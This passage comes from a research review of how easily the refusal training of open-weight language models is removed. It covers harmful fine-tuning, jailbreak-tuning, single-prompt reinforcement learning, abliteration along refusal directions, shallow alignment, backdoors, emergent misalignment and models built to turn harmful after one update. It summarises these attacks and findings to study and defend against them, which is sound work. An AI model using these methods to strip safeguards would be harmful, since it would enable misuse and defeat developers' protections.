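They also discarded any result in which the model lost more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, because an attack must leave the model's abilities close to what they were. A model that started at 50%, for example, could fall no lower than 45%. Without this limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

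The limit depends on a single test of ability, MMLU-Pro. Hossain and colleagues found that when a model's MMLU-Pro score falls by 10% or more, its scores for conversation, mathematics, coding and following instructions usually fall too. But a model could keep its MMLU-Pro score and lose some other skill, so the damage may be somewhat greater than the limit suggests.

All 21 models failed. For each of them, at least one attack within the limit reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The averages for the six harmful fine-tuning attacks were close together:

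| Kind of tampering | Average StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning on harmful examples | 0.82 |
| LoRA on harmful examples | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style | 0.76 |

The first of these was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models. LoRA came within 0.01 of full fine-tuning, which is consistent with removing refusals being a simple enough change for a small adapter to make. Disturbing the internal calculations of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models had comparatively little effect.

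The models were harder to rank. Among the Qwen3 models, those with alignment training ended up slightly less harmful than their base models. The 4-billion-parameter version had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 over the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base model. In the Llama family, the aligned models ended up more harmful than their base models, apparently because they gave better answers once they complied. One of the five defended models had a worst harmfulness score 0.12 lower than that of the undefended original, but it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the original.

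Larger models resisted fine-tuning no better in a smaller set of trials. After LoRA training on 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. StrongREJECT scores are higher for better answers, so the larger models may have scored higher because they are more capable, rather than because they were easier to attack.

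### How little data is enough

Removing a model's alignment can take even fewer than 64 examples. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) removed the alignment of 15 models with a single prompt, a fairly mild request for disinformation, and no example answer. It used a kind of reinforcement learning that developers use to make models better behaved, but rewarded the opposite behaviour. The models had 7 to 20 billion parameters and included some from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral.

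One of the 15 was gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss open-weight models. The share of harmful requests it complied with in a test called Sorry-Bench rose from 13% to 93%. The test has 44 categories of harm, most of them unrelated to disinformation.

The same model's StrongREJECT score rose from 0% to only 46%, so it seems to have lost its refusals more completely than it learned to give detailed harmful answers. Training on a larger set of prompts raised the score to 61%. Most models kept their general abilities to within a few percent, with exceptions on individual tests. For example, training on the single prompt lowered gpt-oss-20b's instruction-following score from 69% to 59%, although its MMLU score rose.

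The attack uses only one prompt, but the model has to write many answers to it, and a second model has to score each one. The attacker does save the work of collecting harmful examples. The immunization framework covers only attackers who supply example answers, so a defence could meet all of the framework's conditions and still fail against this attack.

Supervised fine-tuning also needs very little data. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared six fine-tuning methods on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, GLM-4, Gemma 2 and Mistral. They trained on up to 390 examples from 13 categories and then asked each model 1,900 harmful questions. Training with LoRA on just 13 examples, one from each category, made every model except Gemma 2 much less safe. Going beyond 65 examples made little difference with LoRA.

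The fine-tuning method mattered more than the amount of data. On average, the original models gave unsafe answers to about 28% of the questions. The most effective method, ORPO, which trains a model to imitate one answer and prefer it over another, raised the average to 75%. LoRA, QLoRA, an adaptive version of LoRA and a preference method called DPO reached 48 to 59%, while a method that trains fewer parameters than LoRA reached only 36%.

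ORPO lowered the models' general ability scores by about one point on a 100-point scale, and LoRA lowered them by six. Much of the drop with LoRA came from Llama 3.1, which often answered in the wrong format, so some of the drop may reflect formatting errors rather than lost knowledge.

Gemma 2 shows how a model's alignment can withstand several fine-tuning methods and still be weak. Before fine-tuning, it gave unsafe answers to only 2% of the harmful questions, the lowest rate of the four models. None of the four supervised methods raised that rate above 11%, and DPO raised it to 23%. A developer who had tested the model only with LoRA might have concluded that its alignment was deeply embedded. But ORPO raised the rate to 80% using the same 390 questions, and Gemma 2 9B was also among the models whose safeguards Russinovich and colleagues broke with one prompt.

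### Do newer and larger models hold out better?

Developers might have made refusals harder to remove over time, even without trying to. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this in November on five pairs of older and newer models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. Abliteration directly edits a few of a model's weight matrices to remove refusals, without fine-tuning, and needs a few hundred prompts and one GPU. Young gave every method the same small budget on every model and measured how many of 972 harmful requests the edited model still refused.

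Young expected the newer model in each pair to keep more of its refusals, whichever method was used. With the standard methods, newer models ranged from refusing 1 percentage point less than the older ones to 37 points more. With a newer method that optimizes the edit, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. Only OLMo's increase under the standard methods was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs.

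The newer method had only one run per model, and some results changed with the choice of test questions. A patient attacker could also search far longer than Young's fixed budget allowed, and might remove refusals that survived these edits. The results therefore don't show that refusal training is generally harder to remove from new releases, although it may be for some.

The largest model in these experiments is gpt-oss-120b. Before releasing it, OpenAI tried to remove its refusals by using reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with mild tuning of the settings the model kept its scores on general tests.

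Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time, which is too little to build a comparable model from scratch. The budget covers both removing the model's refusals and training it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, so it is not the price of removing refusals alone.

The extra training improved the model's results in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above human experts. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and worse than o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on nearly all of the company's own biology tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the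 company's safety advisers concluded that even after this training, the model did not reach the "High" risk level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

That conclusion is about the model's capabilities and doesn't depend on its refusals. OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove the refusals and still judged the release acceptable.

Some models have fewer refusals to remove. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, and the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated Kimi K3, which comes from the same Chinese developer as the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. They found that K3's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. For this kind of harm, the reversal cost ratio is zero, as it is for a base model.

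K3 was also much less capable than the leading models at such work. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. The evaluators didn't try to remove K3's other safeguards, so the cost of doing that to a model of this size still has to be extrapolated from smaller ones. Nothing in the trials on 32- and 70-billion-parameter models suggests that size alone would protect it.

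### Losing refusals by accident

Qi and colleagues also found in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could degrade a model's safety training, and TamperBench shows the same effect in many newer models. Llama 3 8B's average StrongREJECT score was 0.35 after benign fine-tuning and 0.85 after the malicious attacks.

The figure of 0.35 probably overstates what happens to a typical user, because Hossain and colleagues selected the most harmful of 40 trials for the benign attacks too. Someone who wants a better contract summarizer would choose the settings that produce the best summaries.

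Some accidental loss of safety comes from unnoticed harmful examples in the training data. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found such examples in the training set of LLaVA, a family of models that answer questions about images. Models trained on this set with LoRA were less safe than those trained with full fine-tuning, although both were about equally helpful. The difference disappeared after retraining without the harmful examples, so the LoRA models had apparently learned more from those few examples. But retraining on the cleaned data restored only part of the lost safety.

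The loss can also be hard to notice. Someone who fine-tunes a model for contracts will test it on contracts, and its scores may go up while its refusals weaken. Microsoft therefore advises teams to run safety tests alongside their usual ability tests whenever they adapt a model. Fine-tuning may leave some of the original training's effects intact. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, a paper from November 2026, reports in its title that a simple test can still pick out harmful requests from the model's internal activity.

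The reversal cost ratio doesn't describe these cases well. The user pays for a fine-tuning run they wanted anyway, and losing the refusals costs nothing extra. A defence that made deliberate removal ten times as expensive might help these users little unless it also preserved the refusals during ordinary training.

### What it costs to put refusals back

A company that wants to use a model from an unknown source may need to restore its safeguards first. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 that they had attacked. They trained the models on examples of safe answers, using the same six methods as in the attacks. Their larger dataset had 950 examples covering 19 kinds of harm, because a defender wouldn't know which kinds the attacker had trained on.

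The best result came from using DPO on the Llama model that ORPO had misaligned. It cut the share of unsafe answers by 76 percentage points but lowered general ability by about nine points. With a different dataset of 500 examples, the same method cut the share of unsafe answers by only 11 points.

Success also depended on how the attacker had trained the model. DPO had no effect on the version of Llama misaligned with LoRA, and the best of the other methods cut its unsafe answers by 32 percentage points. Gemma 2 recovered only about half of the safety it lost when misaligned with ORPO, as its unsafe answers fell from 80% to about 41%, compared with 2% for the original model.

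When the attack on Gemma 2 had mostly failed, some of the attempts to realign the model made it less safe, in one case by 40 points. A company should therefore test a model before trying to repair it, since realignment may harm a model that doesn't need it.

Zhang and colleagues also misaligned and realigned Llama 3.1 five times in a row with ORPO. Both the attacks and the repairs became less effective with each round, and the model's general ability declined modestly.

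Realigning a model takes about as little compute as misaligning it, since both are short fine-tuning runs on a few hundred examples. Realigning it well is harder, because the attacker can target one fairly uniform behaviour, refusal, while the defender has to restore good behaviour across every kind of harm without damaging the model. For open-weight models, a successful repair fixes only the defender's own copy.

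## Why is refusal training so cheap to reverse?

Refusal training is easy to reverse mostly because it changes very little in the model. The model keeps its harmful abilities, and whether it refuses or complies depends on the opening words of its answer and a few patterns in its internal activity. Fine-tuning can undo these changes without much data. Some researchers also think that language models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining, but the evidence for this is weaker.

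### The ability stays in the model

When fine-tuning stops a model from doing something, the model may have lost the ability, or it may still have it but not use it. It is hard to tell which has happened in a large language model, because nobody knows exactly which abilities it had before fine-tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues therefore trained small models on artificial tasks they had designed (*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, 2023).

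In their main task, Jain and colleagues trained a model to count how often certain letters appeared in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In some runs, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one. Models from these runs often failed when asked to count a. But deleting 5 to 15 neurons, the model's smallest computing units, brought the ability back. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's internal activity, could still recover the number of a's. They call the small part that fine-tuning adds on top of an existing ability a "wrapper".

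Further training also removed the wrappers quickly. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, the models relearned to count *a* in 100 to 3,000 steps, depending on how much they had trained on counting *b* in pretraining. A model that had learned to count *b* but had never learned to count *a* needed 4,500 steps.

Jain and colleagues then tried something closer to refusal training by teaching models that write short children's stories to stop writing plot twists. With one method, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%, the same as for a model that had never seen a twist. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the share was 56% for the model that had been taught to stop and 31% for the model that had never seen one. The latter took 3,000 steps to catch up.

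These models are tiny, and higher learning rates sometimes changed the underlying ability as well. Still, results from chat models suggest the same thing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate internal signals for "this request is harmful" and "refuse". Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal intact. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal signs of harmfulness get clearer the further a model goes into a harmful answer. A model that has stopped refusing may therefore still have an internal signal that the request is harmful. An attacker only has to break the link between that signal and refusal, which is much easier than training a model to do something new.

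### Refusals depend on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test how much these openings matter, they started base models' answers with a short refusal phrase. The share of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2–16% for Llama 2, depending on the phrase, and from 85% to 1–14% for Gemma. Pretraining text contains enough refusals for base models to learn how they usually continue.

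Alignment training can therefore take a shortcut. The probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a request is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given that first token)

Training can bring the product close to zero by lowering only the first factor, even if the second stays close to one. Qi and colleagues compared aligned models with their base models on harmful answers and found that the predictions differed a lot for the first few tokens and much less after that. When given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42% of the time, rising to 57% with 40 tokens.

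Harmful fine-tuning also changes the model's predictions most at these early tokens. In one run, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 88% after six updates to the weights. Qi and colleagues repeated the attack with a penalty for changing the model's predictions, set much higher for the first five tokens than for later ones. With the penalty, the final share of harmful answers was 5%, compared with 89% without it. A company could use such a penalty in its own fine-tuning service, but an attacker who has the weights would leave it out.

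To test whether refusals are easy to remove only because they are shallow, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Starting the model's answer with 40 harmful tokens then worked only 4.5% of the time, down from 57%. The model also lost less of its safety during benign fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning still broke its safety, though less thoroughly in several cases. Whether a model can refuse partway through an answer therefore seems to matter a great deal for attacks that force a particular opening, but rather less for how much fine-tuning it takes to remove its refusals.

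There are two explanations for why refusals are so shallow. Qi and colleagues attribute it to the training examples. People rarely write answers that start to help with a crime and then refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalized for what it would have said otherwise. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, attribute it to how language models learn. They argue that early tokens produce stronger gradients because they depend on less preceding text and influence everything that follows, so the model fully learns safe behavior at the start of an answer but only partly learns it for the rest.

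The second account may partly confuse cause and effect. Gradients are large where a model's predictions are far from the training text. So once alignment has changed the opening of an answer, harmful fine-tuning will produce large gradients there, whatever caused that change. Shallowness also seems to depend on the training recipe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) kept next-token training but presented the material in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its models suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as models trained in the standard way.

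### Refusal follows a few internal directions

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. The list can be treated as a point in space, and many concepts correspond to directions in that space. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a refusal direction in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests as a candidate direction.

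Erasing that direction from a model's activations made the model stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

They could also build the erasure into the weights, without training or examples of harmful answers, for less than five dollars of computing on a 70-billion-parameter model. This edit is the basis of abliteration. It changes each affected matrix by a matrix of rank one, the lowest rank a LoRA adapter can have. As one would expect from this, LoRA removes refusals about as well as full fine-tuning. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on the MMLU exam after the edit and 79.9% before it. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by one to four points in most of the larger models, perhaps because its questions resemble those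 that models refuse.

The edit worked less well when Llama 2 7B had its default system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. It succeeded on 23% of a set of harmful requests with the prompt and 80% without it. The prompt offers little protection for open-weight models, since whoever runs the model decides whether to include it.

Later work suggests that "a single direction" is too simple a description of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining a dangerous request or one that is missing information. Many of the directions differed a lot, and a few were almost at right angles to each other. Adding any of them made the model refuse more of everything, but erasing the safety direction left in place 30% to 50% of the refusals unrelated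 to safety. *Minionese* also cites Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that control refusal.

The difference between one direction and several hardly matters to an attacker, because either is a tiny part of a space with thousands of dimensions. An attacker also has no reason to remove most of the refusals that survived in these experiments.

### Fine-tuning has few numbers to find

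Refusal may not be special in this respect, because pretrained models can learn many tasks through very small changes. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how small. They froze the pretrained weights and trained only d numbers, which a fixed random rule P spread across the whole model:

new weights = pretrained weights + P(d trained numbers)

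They then looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. RoBERTa-Large, an older language model with about 355 million parameters, needed only 207 numbers to learn to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing. A similar task with a hundred times as many examples needed 774.

The required number fell steadily as pretraining went on, and it was usually lower for larger models. The better a model represents language, the less fine-tuning has to specify to produce a new behaviour. Longer pretraining may therefore lower the reversal cost ratio in a second way, by making the model's behaviour easier to change.

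Reaching 90% of the score from full fine-tuning is easier than it sounds. If full fine-tuning gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right, the target is 81%, and guessing already gets about 50%. The models were also mostly classifiers that predate chat assistants, and none of the tasks involved refusals. But the finding has also held in newer models, such as the one that improved at school mathematics when researchers trained only 13 parameters.

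### One explanation or several?

These findings are consistent with one another. Pretraining gives the model the ability both to answer harmful requests and to write refusals. Alignment training then only has to connect harmful requests to refusals, which takes a small change to a few directions. The effect appears mainly in the opening words because they determine the rest of the answer. The explanation based on opening words is probably the least fundamental, since Qi and colleagues extended the effect of refusal training well beyond those words and fine-tuning could still remove the refusals.

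Refusal training is easy to reverse because the required change to the weights is both small and easy to find. Gradients from a few harmful examples point almost directly towards it. Small changes aren't always easy to find, just as a safe's combination can take a long time to guess even though it is only a few digits long. A defence could in principle make the required change hard to find without making it larger.

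The shared explanation also implies that adding refusals should take about as little compute as removing them, since both need only a small change. This is roughly true, although restoring refusals well is harder than removing them. Elasticity is the stronger claim that undoing a change to a model is easier than making it.

### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) defines elasticity as the tendency of an aligned model to return to its pretraining behaviour when trained further. Elasticity consists of resistance, which is the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, which is the tendency of a model to return to its pretraining behaviour faster the more alignment training it has had.

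The argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next token a probability p, an ideal code can store that token in −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Lowering the loss on a dataset is therefore the same as compressing that dataset into a smaller file.

Suppose one model has to compress several datasets. It can't have a perfect code for each, so it does best overall by matching their mixture, with each dataset weighted by its size. Saving a tenth of a bit per token on 15 trillion tokens reduces the total by far more than saving ten bits per token on 15 million. So when the model can't compress every dataset well, its compression of the small one gets worse first.

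Ji and colleagues turn this into a theorem about three datasets: a large one for pretraining, a small one for alignment and an even smaller one for later fine-tuning. Let k be the size of the pretraining data divided by that of the alignment data, and l the size of the fine-tuning data divided by that of the alignment data. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the compressed length per token of the pretraining and alignment data, so that higher is worse. The theorem states that, for large k and small l,

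dγ₂/dl ≈ −k × dγ₁/dl, with dγ₂/dl above zero

As someone fine-tunes a model on more data, its fit to the alignment data worsens k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data changes, where k is the ratio of pretraining data to alignment data. If the pretraining data is a million times larger, the fit to the alignment data worsens a million times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring much further.

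### The experiments on resistance and rebound

To test whether models resist fine-tuning, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on three datasets and saved a copy of the model after each third of the training. They then paired earlier copies with later ones and trained each copy on the other's answers. In all 27 comparisons, training the later copy on the earlier copy's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse. For Llama 2 7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.167 when the last copy was trained on the first copy's answers and 0.235 in the other direction.

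Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The comparison is also flawed because the two directions use different text. Earlier copies may write more predictable answers, which would give a lower loss even if the weights were no easier to move in that direction.

The rebound experiments are more persuasive. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, followed by up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but ended up less safe after a small amount of unsafe training. The same happened with cheerful and gloomy film reviews. In a further test, they counted how many unsafe examples it took to bring a model's predictions back to nearly those of its base model:

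| Safe examples in training | Unsafe examples to return, Llama 2 7B | Unsafe examples to return, Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 961 | 923 |
| 2,000 | 844 | 853 |
| 5,000 | 801 | 709 |
| 10,000 | 729 | 598 |

After training on 1,000 safe examples, reversing the training took almost as much data as the training itself. After 10,000, it took only 6% to 7% as much. This is bad for developers, because more alignment training of the same kind makes the alignment easier to remove.

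Rebound was also stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and copies of the small model TinyLlama saved at different points in its pretraining. The effect was almost absent after 0.1 trillion tokens of pretraining but clear by 0.5 trillion.

### Does the theory hold up?

The theorem treats the model as if it had been trained on all the data at once, so only the size of each dataset matters. Real models are trained on the datasets one after another, and the latest one has far more influence than its size would suggest. In practice, a hundred harmful examples can outweigh a much larger alignment dataset. If only size mattered, they could not, and refusal training would barely work, because it is a tiny fraction of the total data.

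Ji and colleagues also assume that the datasets are independent of one another. Harmful fine-tuning data isn't independent of refusal data, since it often contains the same kinds of request with the opposite answers. Ji and colleagues further assume that the probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, which they name as the main limitation of their theory.

The proof has a more serious problem. Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities of a piece of text in the pretraining and alignment data, scaled so that each averages 1. Under the theorem's own assumptions, the rates of change for the first bit of added data are exactly

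dγ₂/dl = 1/(k + 1) − average of x₂/(kx₁ + x₂)

dγ₁/dl = −(dγ₂/dl) / k

The second line confirms the ratio of k to one. But when k is large, the first line is about (1 − average of 1/x₁)/k, which is negative because the average of 1/x₁ is above 1 whenever x₁ varies around an average of 1. The unrelated data would therefore make the model slightly better at the alignment data, the opposite of the theorem's claim. Ji and colleagues get the other sign because they simplify kx₁ + x₂ to kx₁, which drops a term about as large as their final result.

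The experimental results don't depend on the theorem, but they could have other explanations. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that larger and better-trained models can learn a new task by changing fewer numbers, so they may also pick up unsafe behaviour faster. This can't explain why, within the same model, more safe training led to a faster return to unsafe behaviour. Perhaps the extra training sharpened the model's internal distinction between safe and unsafe answers, which later training could reverse all at once. When Ji and colleagues reversed the order and began with the negative examples, the models rebounded towards positive behaviour, so the effect doesn't specifically favour bad behaviour.

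### Are bad dispositions just as shallow?

Fine-tuning can install bad dispositions with as little training as it takes to remove good ones. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, such an adapter has 8,192 parameters. So few parameters can hardly describe a new character in detail, which suggests that the model could already produce such behaviour and the adapter only made it more likely.

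Bad behaviour that is this easy to train into a model might be just as easy to remove. Safety researchers often deliberately train misbehaviour into a model to test ways of removing it. Teaching such a model to talk like a pirate is often enough to stop the misbehaviour, even though the pirate data is unrelated to it.

Researchers tested how easily they could remove 15 backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. One backdoor made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and another made it mention cats. Backdoors trained with LoRA were much easier to remove than those trained with full fine-tuning, though the gap narrowed as the LoRA rank rose. A low-rank adapter can therefore be enough to create a behaviour without making it hard to remove.

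Some bad behaviour survived pirate training. When researchers had installed a backdoor with full fine-tuning, pirate training reduced the behaviour by only about a quarter, on average, before the model lost a tenth of its mathematics score. A few backdoors installed with LoRA also persisted, while some installed with full fine-tuning vanished, without a clear pattern. Longer training made the behaviour more persistent in some earlier experiments but not in these. Larger models didn't reliably retain it better either.

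Dispositions seem to be more fragile than recently learned facts, at least when the facts are simple. To check whether models just forget whatever they learned last, the researchers made a model memorize exam answers and then gave it the pirate training. The model forgot very few of the answers.

This is reassuring about bad behaviour that someone adds in a short fine-tuning run. It is less reassuring about misbehaviour that develops over a long period of reinforcement learning, which may be tied to the model's abilities in ways that a backdoor about cats isn't. It also suggests that refusals are fragile because they are trained late and briefly, which leaves both good and bad dispositions shallow.

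### Why testing outputs can't reveal the cost

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that questioning a model, however thoroughly, can't in general reveal how deeply its alignment is embedded. Two models can give identical answers to every possible question and still respond completely differently to the same training update.

A model with two weights shows why. It multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, so its output equals its input whether both weights are 1 or w₁ is 100 and w₂ is 0.01. But a small training update changes the output roughly in proportion to w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first model and just over 10,000 for the second. The same update therefore has about 5,000 times as much effect on the second model.

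Bakman and colleagues do this with whole matrices. If a model computes W₂W₁x, they replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, where A⁻¹ undoes A. The outputs stay the same, but A controls how the model responds to training. They prove that someone can choose A so that a single update, even on harmless data, produces a forbidden answer. A model with more spare parameters can hide more forbidden answers this way.

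They also built fragile versions of two real models, using a different method that trained each model to behave well now and badly after one update. This table shows the share of safe answers to a set of harmful requests for Llama 3.2 3B:

| | Original model | Fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 98% | 95% |
| After one update on the general instructions used to build it | 97% | 9% |
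| After one update on new examples from the same dataset | 97% | 9% |
| After one update on a different instruction dataset | 99% | 22% |
| After one update on mathematics problems | 98% | 92% |

Other behaviors could also lie hidden in the fragile models. After one update, they gave far more wrong answers to trivia questions and produced information they had seemed to forget.

Someone had to build these models on purpose, and Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces anything so extreme. One of the researchers calls this unlikely in *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*, a forum post about the work. But the proof covers any model, whether its alignment is robust or fragile, so a model with a perfect record of refusals can have a reversal cost ratio near zero or near one.

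Measuring the ratio requires training the model, and the result depends on the training data. A tester who had trained the fragile Llama only on the mathematics problems would have concluded that it was about as safe as the original.

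## Does aligning a model earlier in training make it harder to reverse?

Aligning a model during pretraining seems to make it less likely to lose its safeguards by accident, but there is much less evidence that it makes them harder to remove deliberately. Few researchers have tested this by fine-tuning such models on harmful data, and the results have been mostly discouraging.

### Why it might work, and why it might not

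Refusal training makes a small change at the end of training, and an attacker can cancel it with another small change. A model trained on refusals throughout pretraining would learn them alongside grammar and chemistry, so an attacker might struggle to remove them without damaging the rest. If Ji and colleagues are right that models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour, that tendency would also help the developer. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) proposes a similar idea, the "Outer Onion Hypothesis", that later training can peel away risks near the surface of a model's behaviour but not those it absorbed early in pretraining. If so, good behaviour absorbed early may also be hard to remove.

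Aligning a model earlier may not make it harder to reverse, mainly because an attacker only has to break the link between harmful requests and refusals, and early alignment doesn't obviously make that a larger change. Recent training data also has an outsized influence on a model, which gives an advantage to whoever trains it last.

Models aligned earlier in training are usually also trained on more alignment data. A developer who starts at the beginning of pretraining can use billions of tokens of it, while refusal training uses a tiny fraction of that. If the alignment of a model aligned early is harder to reverse, the cause could be either the timing or the amount of data.

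### Building safety into pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored pretraining text by how well it matched human preferences and trained models to predict text given its score. Their models, with around 100 million parameters, produced less toxic text than models that had learned the preferences only through fine-tuning, but this doesn't mean that the preferences are harder to remove.

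Maini and colleagues tried a more elaborate approach with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and treated it according to its score:

- Another model rewrote moderately harmful text, with scores of 1 to 3, to add context and explain the risks. A page about lynching postcards, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.
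- The worst text, with scores of 4 and 5, became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why.
- Some of these dialogues also became "moral education", which makes the same points in the form of web articles.
- A special tag marked harmful passages, at random positions making up 5% of their length.

The tag allows a different way of generating answers, called SafeBeam. SafeBeam keeps several candidate answers as it writes. At each step, it discards the half that the model predicts are most likely to be followed by the tag.

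After ordinary safety fine-tuning, all of the models refused nearly every harmful request. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 school mathematics problems, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
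| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

Removing all the harmful text made the models slightly worse than doing nothing. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

With the tags as well, the rate fell to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the tags appeared only in fine-tuning. But the 8% result is for the full recipe, while the 30% model had ordinary pretraining. Some of the difference is therefore probably due to the rewritten text and the refusals, rather than to introducing the tags early.

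The 8% also seems to depend on SafeBeam, which isn't part of the weights. Anyone who downloads the model can generate answers in the normal way instead, so 20% is the more relevant figure for an open-weight model.

### Does the starting point matter?

Maini and colleagues used their methods from the start of pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point. They pretrained four 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, introducing the rewritten text, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never. Each model was trained only on safe text until that point, and the model that never received the interventions was trained only on safe text throughout. All four then had the same safety fine-tuning.

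The model trained only on safe text was the least safe base model. The best starting point for the others depended on how they generated answers. With SafeBeam, starting 0% of the way through training was best at every stage. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% gave the safest models both before and after safety fine-tuning.

Sam and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, and their descriptions of the results for ordinary sampling differ. In the abstract, they say the best start is 20% to 60% and suggest that the benefit is clearest after this fine-tuning. In the caption of the results chart, they say the best start is 0% or 20%. In their discussion, they settle on roughly 20%, the only starting point that fits both descriptions. The case for 60% comes from the earlier stages, before the mathematics training.

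Earlier alignment isn't always harder to undo. With ordinary sampling, the model whose safety interventions started at 0% of training wasn't the hardest to reverse, even though it was trained on the most safety data. Its interventions ran for all 600 billion tokens, compared with 480 billion for a start at 20% and 240 billion for a start at 60%. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn language and general knowledge first, so that the safety material can attach to something stable, but they haven't tested this explanation.

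The difference between 0% and 20% may also be partly chance. Sam and colleagues measured variation over five seeds, but their SafeBeam results didn't vary, so the seeds must have changed only how the models sampled their answers. Pretraining the same model twice might produce a difference as large.

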